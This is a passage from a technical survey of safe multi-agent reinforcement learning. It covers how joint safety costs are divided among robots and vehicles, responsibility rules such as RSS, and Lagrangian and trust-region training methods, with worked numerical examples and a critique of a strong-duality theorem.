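The sensitivities measure how much an action matters but not whether it helps or harms, so a robot that pushes the load away from the obstacle can be assigned as much cost as one that pushes it closer. Training partly corrects for this by comparing each robot's cost with the cost the algorithm predicted. If an influential robot's action makes the violation smaller than predicted, the robot becomes more likely to repeat that action.

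Timing could be a bigger problem, because the weights depend on each robot's influence at the step when the violation grows. Suppose one robot shoves the load towards the obstacle and backs away, and another is trying to stop the load when it hits. By then the first robot has little influence, so it receives almost none of the penalty, and most of it goes to the robot that tried to stop the load.

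### Results in transport, navigation and traffic

*SafeDiSTL* tests the method on three simulated tasks, with six training runs for each. It compares the method with MAPPO, which learns from reward alone, and with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two constrained methods by Gu and colleagues. In the transport task, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles. The table gives the *safe-success rate*, the share of episodes in which the team completes the task and violates no constraint.

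| Obstacles | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Two | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Three | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

SafeDiSTL did best in every row, but its rates of safe delivery are low. Even with one obstacle, nearly two thirds of episodes ended in failure or a violation. With three obstacles, only 3.5% of episodes avoided both, and SafeDiSTL's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian was small compared with the variation between training runs, so it could be chance. SafeDiSTL's caution also reduced deliveries. With one obstacle, it delivered the package in 42% of episodes, compared with 76% for MAPPO. However, it kept the package clear of the obstacle in 82% of episodes, compared with only 10% for MAPPO.

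In the navigation task, four robots must pass through gaps in two barriers while staying close enough together to communicate. SafeDiSTL had a safe-success rate of 43.9%, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4% for MACPO and 0.8% for MAPPO. Its advantage came from reaching the goal more often. Its robots stayed connected in 55% of episodes, slightly fewer than the 57% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

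In the traffic task, six agents each control how many vehicles leave their district for a shared city centre. The centre has a limit of about 8,786 vehicles, above which traffic becomes very slow. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, while MACPO completed 48% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42%. All three constrained methods spent less than 1% as much time above the limit as MAPPO did.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of attribution, because the two constrained baselines also count costs differently and train a separate network for each agent. A better test keeps the rest of the method and charges the agents equally. *SafeDiSTL* reports four such variants, which differ in how they count the cost and adjust the penalty. The best of them reached a safe-success rate of 5.6% in transport with one obstacle and 12% in navigation, compared with 35.6% and 43.9% for influence-based charges.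 One equal-charge variant kept the package clear in 74% of transport episodes but delivered it in only 0.5%, which is the kind of deadlock we would expect from the warehouse example.

In traffic, however, an equal-charge variant completed 79% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 71% for SafeDiSTL, and spent almost as little time above the limit as SafeDiSTL did. This is probably because the six agents have similar roles. If each agent's vehicles add about equally to congestion in the centre, equal charges are already close to right, and estimating the weights may only add noise. Equal charges are therefore a sensible first choice when the agents are interchangeable.

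### Side effects that no agent causes alone

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers robots that cause no trouble when they work alone. In one example, warehouse robots carry shelves through a narrow corridor. One large shelf is no problem, but several at once block the corridor for human workers. The robots' models describe only their own tasks, so they don't represent a blocked corridor.

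In the RECON method, each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for the plans' combined side effects, and a second component divides it among the robots. Finally, each robot plans again, giving its task priority over reducing its share of the penalty.

RECON divides the penalty by *counterfactual blame*, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one robot had acted differently. It changes only the features that cause the side effect. For the blocked corridor, RECON asks what the penalty would be if the robot carried a different size of shelf, and leaves its position alone. Let R be the current penalty, Rᵢ the lowest penalty that a change to robot i alone could produce, and M the highest penalty possible in any state. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot i's share is

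Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ, where bᵢ = ½(M + R − Rᵢ).

Suppose M is 10 and R is 6. Robot A could have reduced the penalty to 2, but robot B could not have changed it. Then b is 7 for A and 5 for B, so A receives a penalty of 3.5 and B receives 2.5. B receives a large share even though it couldn't have helped.

The feature of the formula that makes this look unfair helps when two robots each do enough to cause the harm. Suppose one large shelf is enough to block a corridor, and A and B each bring one. Changing either shelf alone leaves the corridor blocked, so a rule that charged each robot only for the difference it made would charge both nothing. RECON would charge each robot half. The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, also handles such cases by averaging a robot's contribution over all groups of the others, but 25 robots can form more than 33 million groups.

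The initial plans reveal only some of the possible side effects, and robots may cause others when they change their plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore also train a model to predict penalties in states the initial plans didn't reach.

RECON produced lower penalties than the other methods in tests in a simulated warehouse, a kitchen and an underwater task in which robots carrying chemical samples can damage coral, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, it took about 12 minutes in the warehouse and almost three and a half hours in the kitchen. In a test with two real robots, the version with the prediction model spent 10% of its time in states with side effects, compared with 40% for robots that ignored side effects. The layout of the room made it impossible to avoid such states completely.

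RECON puts the task first, so a robot will keep causing a side effect if the only way to avoid it would make the task take longer. That may be acceptable for an inconvenience, such as a briefly blocked corridor, but if the side effect is dangerous, such as a blocked fire exit, the designers need a constraint instead. Somebody also has to supply the monitor's penalty function, directly or through human feedback, so RECON can divide the blame only for side effects that people have already recognised.

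### Charging whoever can most easily give way

Neither influence nor blame accounts for how much an agent's own task suffers when it changes its behavior. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two delivery robots at a narrow corridor. One is carrying an urgent package, and the other is on its way to collect a package. Either could wait, but the delay matters more for the robot carrying the urgent package.

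Their method, LiRA, keeps one penalty rate λ for the team's cost and gives each agent a share ρᵢ of it, with the shares adding up to 1. With N agents, agent i trains on

its own reward − N × λ × ρᵢ × the shared cost.

Suppose a collision has a shared cost of 1, λ is 12, and the loaded robot loses 10 by waiting while the empty robot loses 1. With equal shares, each robot loses 12 in a collision, so both wait if each expects the other to drive on. If the empty robot's share is 0.9 and the loaded robot's is 0.1, the empty robot loses 21.6 in a collision and the loaded robot loses 2.4. The empty robot still waits, but the loaded robot no longer has a reason to, because it would lose more by waiting than by colliding.

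To find good shares, LiRA makes temporary copies of the team partway through training. It trains the copies for a few updates and measures the agents' total reward, leaving out the penalties. It uses the results to estimate how changing the shares would affect that total, then adjusts the shares and discards the copies. This adds to the computation needed for training.

Cao and colleagues proved that, in certain well-behaved games, changing the agents' shares of the penalty can change the total reward while every cost that has reached its budget stays at that budget. Policies based on neural networks don't meet the conditions of that proof, so they also tested LiRA in experiments. Across four tasks with between 3 and 400 agents, it raised the total reward by up to 29% compared with equal shares or a separate penalty for each agent. In one task, three buildings shared a limit on electricity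 use. LiRA gave a larger share of the penalty to the two that were cooling their rooms more than necessary, and those two used less electricity and became more comfortable.

### Duties fixed in advance

Designers can also decide before training what each agent must do, as traffic law does for drivers. The best-known scheme of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They begin with the observation that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't escape if the cars around it all steer into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

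- Don't hit someone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the first rule, RSS defines a safe distance between two cars that drive in the same direction. Let v be the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed and T the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time and must then brake by at least b. The front car may brake by at most B. The safe distance is

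d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for T and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance is about 34 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what each driver may assume about the others.

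When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS prescribes a *proper response*. Here the rear car must brake by at least b after its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that cars on a multi-lane road never collide if they all respond properly. The proof works because two cars must come too close before they can collide, and at that moment the proper responses are still enough to prevent a collision. A car surrounded by several others obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved the rules for distance along a lane with a computer theorem prover, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restated RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions.

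RSS also assigns fault for an accident to whoever failed to respond properly, which doesn't always match simpler rules of thumb. For example, when a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red, a car with a green light must still brake for it if there is room to stop.

With fixed duties, the designers don't need to divide a joint cost during training. They can give each car its own cost, such as 1 for every step at which it fails to respond properly. Fixed duties also address the problem of two robots each assuming the other will brake, because the rules specify in advance which one must.

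The guarantee depends on every driver following the rules. Hasuo compares the rules to a contract, in which each driver may rely on the others to comply. He also points out that engineers have to write and prove the rules separately for each of a huge number of types of driving situation. Like a list of hazards, RSS protects only in the situations that somebody has worked out. Perception errors can also undermine the rules.

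### Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

A more flexible approach is to fix the shared limit and adjust each agent's share of it. *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (Lyu, Luo and Dolan, 2023) starts from a barrier function constraint that limits how fast two robots may approach each other. Each robot measures the risk to itself and the risk to the other robot from everything around them. If the risks are R₁ and R₂, robot 1 gets the fraction R₂/(R₁ + R₂) of the allowed approach speed, and robot 2 gets the rest.

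If the limit is 3 m/s and the risks are 2 and 3, robot 1 may approach at up to 1.8 m/s and robot 2 at up to 1.2 m/s. The two speeds add up to the limit, so the pair satisfies the joint constraint without communicating. Lyu and colleagues call each robot's fraction of the limit its "responsibility share", which is confusing because a larger share normally means more freedom. But if the robots are already too close and have to separate, the robot with the larger share must retreat faster.

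In 50 simulated merges on a motorway ramp, none of the three vehicles came within 5 m of another. In a second test, six robots swapped places 4.7% faster than they did with fixed equal shares. The two robots in the middle faced the most risk, so they had little freedom to move and waited while the others circled round them. With equal shares, these two tried to push their way out and got in the others' way.

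In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learned the shares from recordings of traffic in Boston instead of calculating them from a formula. Each car's share is a number, which is positive if the car must do more than an even split would require and negative if it may do less. The joint constraint holds as long as the numbers add up to at least zero and every car does its part. The learned values resemble ordinary driving norms. A car has more responsibility towards the car in front than towards the car behind, and a car waiting at a junction has a responsibility not to interfere with one that is already crossing.

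They tested three rules in 120 simulated scenes. The worst-case rule assumes that other cars may do anything.

| Rule | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Even split | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| Learned shares | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

The learned shares were as safe as the worst-case rule and allowed almost as much progress as the even split. But the difference in violation rates is very small, at one scene versus three out of 120. The safety proof also requires the shares to add up correctly in every state, whereas training only penalises shares that don't, and human drivers never agreed to the shares.

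Later papers choose the shares in other ways. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) also infers them from human behaviour, and *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) has the agents set them by auction.

### Influence, fault and the cheapest avoider

SafeDiSTL measures causal influence, or whose action affected the outcome most, while RSS determines fault, or who broke a rule. LiRA's criterion is close to the *cheapest avoider* in the economics of law, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

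All three can point to different agents. Suppose robot B has right of way at the warehouse crossing and is approaching fast with a tall load. Robot A enters anyway, too late for B to stop without spilling the load. Robot C is just ahead of A and leaving slowly, so A can't get clear. A and B collide, and the violation is 0.2 m.

| Robot | Effect of a small change in its action | Cost of preventing the collision |
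|---|---|---|
| A, which entered without right of way | 10 cm | Backing out and waiting for 10 seconds |
| B, which had right of way | 30 cm | A spilled load |
| C, which was leaving slowly | 20 cm | One second of faster driving |

B has the most influence, A is at fault, and C could avoid the violation most easily. If the whole violation came from a single step, SafeDiSTL's weights would be 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C, so their penalties would be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Under RSS, A would be to blame, and B wouldn't have to brake if the falling load could cause another accident.

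If one company owns all three robots, training should change what C does, because that prevents the next collision with the least total loss. An influence-based charge can do this if the reward includes what each robot gives up. B's charge is the largest, but braking would also lose it the load. C can reduce the violation almost as much with one second of effort, so it gains more by changing. If the designers left spilled loads out of the reward, however, B would seem the easiest robot to change. It would learn to brake hard, which would prevent the collision but spill the load.

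Fault matters more when the robots belong to different companies. If C always makes room, A's owner has no reason to stop A from entering without right of way, and may even gain from it. Duties fixed in advance remove that advantage, and people and robots that never trained with A can rely on them. Designers can combine the two approaches by making each robot's duties separate constraints and dividing only the remaining joint cost by influence. Accident investigators shouldn't treat those charges as a record of fault, because the highest charge in this example goes to B, which followed the rules.

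## Training the agents under constraints

Once the designers have chosen the costs and budgets and divided them among the agents, the agents have to learn policies that stay within their budgets. Most methods either subtract the cost from the return, using a weight that changes during training, or check each policy update against the budget before accepting it. Both approaches work poorly when the budget is zero, so limits that apply in every state require different methods.

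### A penalty that adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* gives each constraint a *multiplier* λ, which is a penalty rate that can't be negative. Let J(π) be the expected return of the joint policy π, C(π) its expected cost and d the budget. The agents then maximise

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

After each round of learning, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agents are over budget and falls while they are under it.

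*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied this method to cooperating teams, with costs that depend on the joint action. For any fixed multipliers, existing algorithms can handle the constrained problem as an unconstrained one with a modified cost.

The two identical cars at the junction show how the update behaves. The budget allows collisions in 1% of encounters. The multiplier acts as the fixed penalty P did earlier, so when λ is at least 1, each car does best to go with probability 1/λ. Suppose the cars find that best choice in every round, λ starts at 8, and η is 800. (The step size is large because collision rates are small numbers.)

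| Round | λ | Each car goes | Collision rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 12.5% | 1.56% | +4.50 |
| 2 | 12.50 | 8.0% | 0.64% | −2.88 |
| 3 | 9.62 | 10.4% | 1.08% | +0.64 |
| 4 | 10.26 | 9.7% | 0.95% | −0.41 |
| 5 | 9.86 | 10.1% | 1.03% | +0.23 |

The multiplier λ overshoots and then swings around 10, the value at which the collision rate is exactly 1%. The swings shrink here, but with a step size above 1,000 they would not die out. With a step size of 100, λ would rise slowly from 8 without overshooting, but the cars would be over budget in every round.

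In real training, the algorithm has to estimate the collision rate from a sample. If each round contains 100 encounters, one collision more or less changes λ by 8. The agents also need time to respond to a new penalty, so λ keeps rising while they are still slowing down, and then stays too high for a while.

Because of these swings, the average cost over training can be within the budget even when the final policy exceeds it. Many convergence proofs cover only the average. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) develops primal-dual methods for a single agent in which the final policy converges too. Whichever method they use, designers should measure the cost of the policy they intend to release, with learning switched off.

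### Checking every update

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) limits how far the policies can move in one update and checks the update's likely effect on the cost before making it. Gu and colleagues built it by combining existing work on constrained policy optimisation for a single agent with an existing scheme in which the agents of a team update one after another.

The scheme uses the *advantage* of a joint action, which is the return it leads to minus the average return from the same state. For any team, the advantage splits into one term per agent:

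A(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = A¹(s, a¹) + A²(s, a¹, a²) + … + Aⁿ(s, a¹, …, aⁿ).

Each term is the amount one agent's action adds to the expected return, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the actions of those after it. If each car at the junction independently goes 10% of the time and the return includes a penalty of 10 for a collision, the average return is 0.1. Car A's choice to go adds 0. If A goes, B's choice to go adds −8.1, while waiting adds 0.9. The terms for (go, go) therefore sum to −8.1, which equals the collision's return of −8 minus the average return of 0.1.

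With this split, B updates after A and takes A's new policy into account. If A now goes more often, going looks worse to B. Two cars that update at the same time can't account for each other's new policies, so they could swing between both waiting and both going.

The cost check rests on a bound. Let Dₕ be the largest *KL divergence*, over all states, between agent h's old and new policies. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Gu and colleagues prove that

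new cost of agent i ≤ old cost + estimated change + ν(D₁ + … + Dₙ),

where ν = 4γM/(1 − γ)² and M is the largest cost advantage, in absolute value, of any action. The estimated change depends only on agent i's own new policy. The last term covers everything that the estimate ignores, including the other agents' changes.

One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Estimate the advantages for the reward and for every cost under the current joint policy.
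2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose the policy that most improves its estimated return, less a penalty for moving far, among nearby policies whose cost bound stays within its budget.
4. Let each later agent do the same. Its return estimate uses the new policies of the agents before it, and its budget shrinks by the amount that their changes might add to its cost.
5. Run the new joint policy to collect fresh experience, and repeat.

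The resulting theorem guarantees that the team's return never falls from one iteration to the next and that every agent's expected cost stays within its budget throughout training. The cost guarantee holds from the beginning only if the initial policy is already safe. The theorem also requires the agents to have exact advantages.

### What the approximations give up

The theorem allows only steps that are far too small for practical use. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, ν is 39,600. If an agent has 0.01 of its budget left for the last term, the KL divergences can add up to at most 0.00000025. A car that goes 10% of the time could then raise that to only about 10.02%.

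The version that Gu and colleagues actually run therefore departs from the theorem in several ways:

- It limits the average KL divergence over the states that the agents visit, instead of the maximum over all states.
- It leaves the last term out of the cost check.
- It replaces the return and cost estimates with straight-line approximations, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one.
- It estimates the advantages from samples with neural networks.

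Leaving out the last term matters most when a hazard is joint. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) uses a KL target of 0.016 in experiments with a related method. A limit that size would let a car raise its probability of going from 10% to about 16% in one update. Suppose the collision budget is 2%. Each car assumes that the other still goes 10% of the time, so it estimates a collision rate of 16% × 10% = 1.6% and accepts the change. But both cars have changed, so the actual rate is 16% × 16%, or about 2.6%. Updating the cars in sequence doesn't prevent this, because the later car uses the earlier car's new policy to estimate the return but not the cost.

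Averaging the KL divergence over states can hide a large policy change in a rare hazardous state. If encounters at the junction make up 1% of the states that a car visits, and its policy changes only there, an average of 0.016 allows a KL divergence of 1.6 at the junction. That is enough to raise the probability of an action from 10% to 88% in one update. The cost check should normally rule out such a jump, but the cost estimates are least reliable in rarely visited states.

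If an update does break a constraint, MACPO takes a *recovery step*. It ignores the reward and moves the agent's policy in the direction that reduces the estimated cost fastest, as far as the KL limit allows. It then tries shorter steps until one is acceptable. Gu and colleagues give the formula for one constraint per agent. With two constraints, the direction that reduces one cost may increase the other. For example, a robot that backs out of the crossing to avoid a collision may block the aisle behind it.

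### MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues' second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, keeps the sequential updates but replaces the cost check with multipliers and the KL limit with *clipping*, a simpler way to discourage large changes. If the clipping range is 0.2, an agent gets no further credit for making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. For example, if going is a good action and a car goes 10% of the time, it gets no further credit for raising that above 12% in that update.

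MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to implement than MACPO because it needs only ordinary gradients. MACPO also needs information about a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters, so a network with 100,000 parameters has a matrix with 10 billion entries. However, MAPPO-Lagrangian can make an update that exceeds the budget, because its multiplier adjusts only afterwards.

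### The first experiments and later comparisons

When Gu and colleagues published the two algorithms in 2021, no public benchmark existed for safe multi-agent learning, so they built two. In most of their tasks, different agents control different joints of a simulated robot, which has to move forward without touching unsafe areas. The robots are a four-legged "ant", a longer ant with many segments, and a two-legged "half-cheetah". In another task, two robot arms have to put a peg in a hole. The researchers ran every method with five random seeds.

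Both algorithms brought the costs close to zero, even from unsafe initial policies. MACPO's costs fell more steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early on because it took only five gradient steps per update. MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward, and on the ant tasks it even beat the unconstrained MAPPO. Neither algorithm beat HAPPO on any task. HAPPO uses the same kind of sequential updates but has no constraints.

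These results showed that constrained training could work for teams. But in most of the tasks the agents are parts of one body, so they can't drive into each other. Later tests on other tasks have been less favourable. In SafeDiSTL's transport task, for instance, MACPO completed no episodes safely.

Patel and Truong compared the methods on seven tasks with a budget of 25, using three seeds. The table gives the final results for two of these tasks. In one, two agents each control some of the joints of a half-cheetah with a speed limit, and in the other, ant robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. Their own method, Co2PO, adds messages between agents.

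| Method | Speed limit: return | Speed limit: cost | Navigation: return | Navigation: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 3,068 | 667 | 1.7 | 78 |
| HAPPO | 2,878 | 532 | 8.8 | 47 |
| MACPO | 657 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 76 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,882 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 56 |
| Co2PO | 2,018 | 15.2 | 2.6 | 79 |

The constrained methods worked as intended with the speed limit, but MACPO was extremely cautious. It used only 2% of its budget and received about a third as much reward as MAPPO-Lagrangian.

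In the navigation task, no method came close to meeting the cost budget, and none did in a harder version either. HAPPO, which ignores costs, had the highest return and the lowest average cost, although its lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian in cost is within the variation between runs. The likely reason for the contrast with the running task is that a running robot can always obey a speed limit by slowing down, whereas a robot that has to find a way round hazards must first learn to navigate, and it can't learn that from a penalty. Longer training might help, since each method had only about 3 million steps.

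### When no single penalty works

The Lagrangian method can also fail for a reason that more training won't fix. The designers want the best return among policies that meet the constraint. In terms of L, this is

P = max over π of (min over λ of L(π, λ)).

Training with multipliers in effect looks for

D = min over λ of (max over π of L(π, λ)).

D is never smaller than P. If the two are equal, which is called *strong duality*, then for some multiplier the best safe policy is also the best penalised policy. Strong duality holds for a single agent under mild conditions, because the agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin before each episode, and some single policy gives the same expected return and cost as the mixture.

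A team whose members randomise independently can't always do this, because a mixture of safe joint policies may not be equivalent to any set of independent policies. Suppose the cars choose (go, wait) in half of their encounters and (wait, go) in the other half. Each car goes half of the time and they never collide. If each car instead decided independently to go with probability 1/2, they would collide in a quarter of their encounters.

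In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur and colleagues use a small game to prove that strong duality can fail as a result. In the game, two agents share a reward, and the expected cost must be at most 1/2.

| | Agent 2 picks X | Agent 2 picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks X | Reward 3, cost 0 | Reward 2, cost 0 |
| Agent 1 picks Y | Reward 2, cost 0 | Reward 4, cost 1 |

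Independent agents do best when each picks Y with probability √½, or about 71%. The probability that both pick Y is then ½, which uses up the budget. The expected reward is about 3.09, which is the value of P.

D is 3.5, reached when the multiplier λ is 1. At that value, (X, X) scores 3 + ½ = 3.5 and (Y, Y) scores 4 − ½ = 3.5, while the best safe policy still scores only 3.09. A learner that finds the best penalised policy will therefore never choose the best safe one. When λ is slightly below 1, both agents pick Y and incur twice the permitted cost, so λ rises. When λ is slightly above 1, both pick X and λ falls, so training keeps alternating between the two.

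The agents could achieve an average reward of 3.5 if they could both see the same coin flip. They would both pick X on heads and both pick Y on tails, and their average cost would be exactly 1/2. They lose the difference between 3.5 and 3.09 because they can't coordinate their random choices.

### A conflicting theorem

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, reach the opposite conclusion for cooperative teams. They state a theorem that strong duality holds in a setting where agents have different partial observations, a finite set of actions and bounded constraint costs.

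Khan and Subramanian specify that each agent randomises independently, with "no common randomness", just as in the game with X and Y. A shared random signal therefore can't reconcile the two results.

That game also fits their model, since the agents can play it once and then move to a state where nothing more happens. There are finitely many actions, the costs are bounded, and (X, X) stays strictly within the budget. The theorem implies that P and D are equal, but direct calculation gives P = 3.09 and D = 3.5, so the theorem can't be right as stated.

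The proof seems to misapply a minimax theorem that holds when the average of any two available strategies is also available. The strategies in the proof are products of independent distributions, and the average of two such products is usually not a product. The argument works if the agents can all observe a suitable random signal before they start, because any mixture of strategies is then available to them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) repeats the theorem and bases a training method on it, so designers who use that method should give the agents such a signal.

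Khan and Subramanian acknowledge in the second paper that a policy that is optimal at the right multiplier may still violate the constraint. They expect this to do little harm in training, where the multiplier keeps changing. In the game with X and Y, however, the changing multiplier makes the agents alternate.

### Ways round the gap

A shared signal is the simplest remedy where the hardware allows it. For example, the cars could use a synchronised clock and let car A go first in even minutes. The solution to the game with X and Y is less attractive because the agents exceed the limit of 1/2 whenever the coin lands on tails. This is acceptable if the limit applies to average energy use, but not if exceeding it means a collision.

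Alatur and colleagues propose changing one agent's policy at a time, starting from a joint policy that meets the constraints. In each round, every agent calculates its best safe policy, assuming the others keep theirs. This is a single-agent problem, so strong duality holds. Only the agent with the largest improvement switches to its new policy. The process stops when no agent can improve by more than a small amount.

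At the junction, with a collision budget of 1%, both cars could start by always waiting. If one car then switches to always going, the other can go 1% of the time. Together they earn 1.01, compared with 0.2 for two identical cars. But the method can also stop before reaching the best outcome. In the game with X and Y, a team that starts at (X, X) stays there with a reward of 3, because either agent would lower the reward to 2 by switching alone.

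Alatur and colleagues prove that their method converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium when the numbers of states and actions are finite. If the agents must safely learn how the environment works, the proven upper bound on the data they need grows with the tenth power of the episode length. Doubling the length multiplies that bound by about 1,000, so the bound is of little use for long tasks.

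*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) instead takes smaller steps by adding a term at each iteration that penalises distance from the current joint policy. Strong duality does hold for these modified problems, so multipliers are useful again within each step.

### Agents with different rewards

Agents that belong to different owners don't maximise the same return, so the usual aim is a *generalised Nash equilibrium*. This is a joint policy that meets the constraints and in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy, unless it breaks a constraint. It is "generalised" because the policies open to each agent depend on the other agents' policies.

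Such equilibria can be very unequal. Suppose each car earns 1 when it goes and gains nothing when the other goes, and the collision budget is again 1%. If both go 10% of the time, neither can go more often without exceeding the budget, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if one car goes 50% of the time and the other 2%, or if one always goes and the other goes 1% of the time. Any two probabilities whose product is 1% will do, so the budget doesn't determine which car has to wait more.

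Giving both cars the same multiplier leaves only three equilibria at the junction. Either both cars go 10% of the time, or one of them always goes and the other goes 1% of the time. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) describes the shared multiplier as an additional player that chooses the penalty and gains when the others break the constraint. The junction meets neither of the conditions the paper assumes to get a single equilibrium, which are linear constraints and a strongly monotone game (roughly, one in which each agent has less and less to gain from pushing further).

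Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study two agents whose interests are directly opposed but who share a constraint. Both are penalized if it is broken. The agents start without knowing how their environments work. Ding and colleagues prove that total *regret* (a measure of how far the agents' play has been from equilibrium) and total constraint violation each grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. The limit on the average violation per episode therefore falls as training goes on.

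The violation in this result is a running total, so episodes under budget offset episodes over it. The result also doesn't apply to collisions, because each agent moves through its own environment and the constraint is a sum of two terms, each depending only on one agent's state and action. Such a sum suits a shared supply of fuel or bandwidth, but it can't single out (go, go), for the same reason that own-action costs can't.

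*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das et al., 2025) allows costs that depend on the joint action. The agents solve the game for the current multiplier, run the resulting policies for a fixed time, update the multiplier from the costs they incurred, and solve the game again with the new multiplier. The paper proves that the sequence of solutions forms a nonstationary Nash equilibrium, one in which the agents' policies change over time.

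This makes the alternation in the game with X and Y part of the solution. If both agents pick X in one period and Y in the next, their average cost is 1/2. They use the changing multiplier as a shared signal. But the guarantee applies to the whole sequence, so the agents have to keep updating the multiplier after training. A designer who stops the updates and keeps the latest policies may be left with (Y, Y). In a later version, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, each agent updates its own multipliers from its own observations.

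All these methods assume that the agents will work in the same environment they trained in. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* drops this assumption and looks for policies that meet the constraints in every environment within a given range. Finding an exact equilibrium is intractable, so the method solves a more conservative version of the problem, again using multipliers. It has so far been tested only in a small grid world.

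### Limits that apply in every state

When the budget is zero, a multiplier λ can never fall, because the cost is never negative. Every violation raises it. For the identical cars at the junction, with a step size of 800 and a starting value of 8, λ would reach about 134 after 1,000 rounds. Each car would then go 0.7% of the time. They would still collide occasionally, so λ would keep rising.

The size of the right multiplier depends on how much slack the constraint has. Khan and Subramanian show that the multiplier is at most the difference between the best conceivable return and the return of some safe policy, divided by how far that policy stays under budget. At the junction with a budget of 1%, a pair that always waits earns 0 and is under budget by 0.01, so the multiplier is at most (2 − 0)/0.01 = 200. With a budget of zero there is no slack, and the formula gives no limit.

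Li and Azizan avoid multipliers by training two sets of policies. One learns only to stay safe, and its safety value function identifies a controlled invariant set, in which the agents can remain safe indefinitely. The other learns to do the task but may use only actions that keep the team in that set. The algorithm alternates between improving the two sets of policies, updating one agent at a time, and Li and Azizan prove that it converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium. In the warehouse, a robot could drive towards the crossing at full speed as long as it could still stop, given what the other robots are doing. The reward doesn't affect which states count as safe, so the agents can't trade safety for a larger reward.

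The *epigraph form* is another way to avoid multipliers. Let T(π) be how much the task costs under policy π, such as the time a delivery takes, and let H(π) be the worst violation at any step, which is negative if the agents keep a margin. The method introduces a target z and looks for the smallest z for which some policy satisfies

max(T(π) − z, H(π)) ≤ 0.

This condition holds only if the delivery takes no longer than z and the agents never violate the specification. Suppose a robot can choose between three policies at the crossing:

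| Policy | Delivery time, T | Worst violation, H | Larger value at z = 12 | Larger value at z = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight through | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Let the other robot pass first | 14 | −0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Park for a minute | 70 | −5 | 58 | 56 |

No policy reaches zero with a target of 12 seconds. Letting the other robot pass reaches zero with a target of 14 seconds, and no smaller target works, so that is the solution. The agents train one policy that takes the target z as an input, and a simple search then finds the smallest safe z. Training should be more stable than with a multiplier, because H isn't multiplied by a number that keeps growing.

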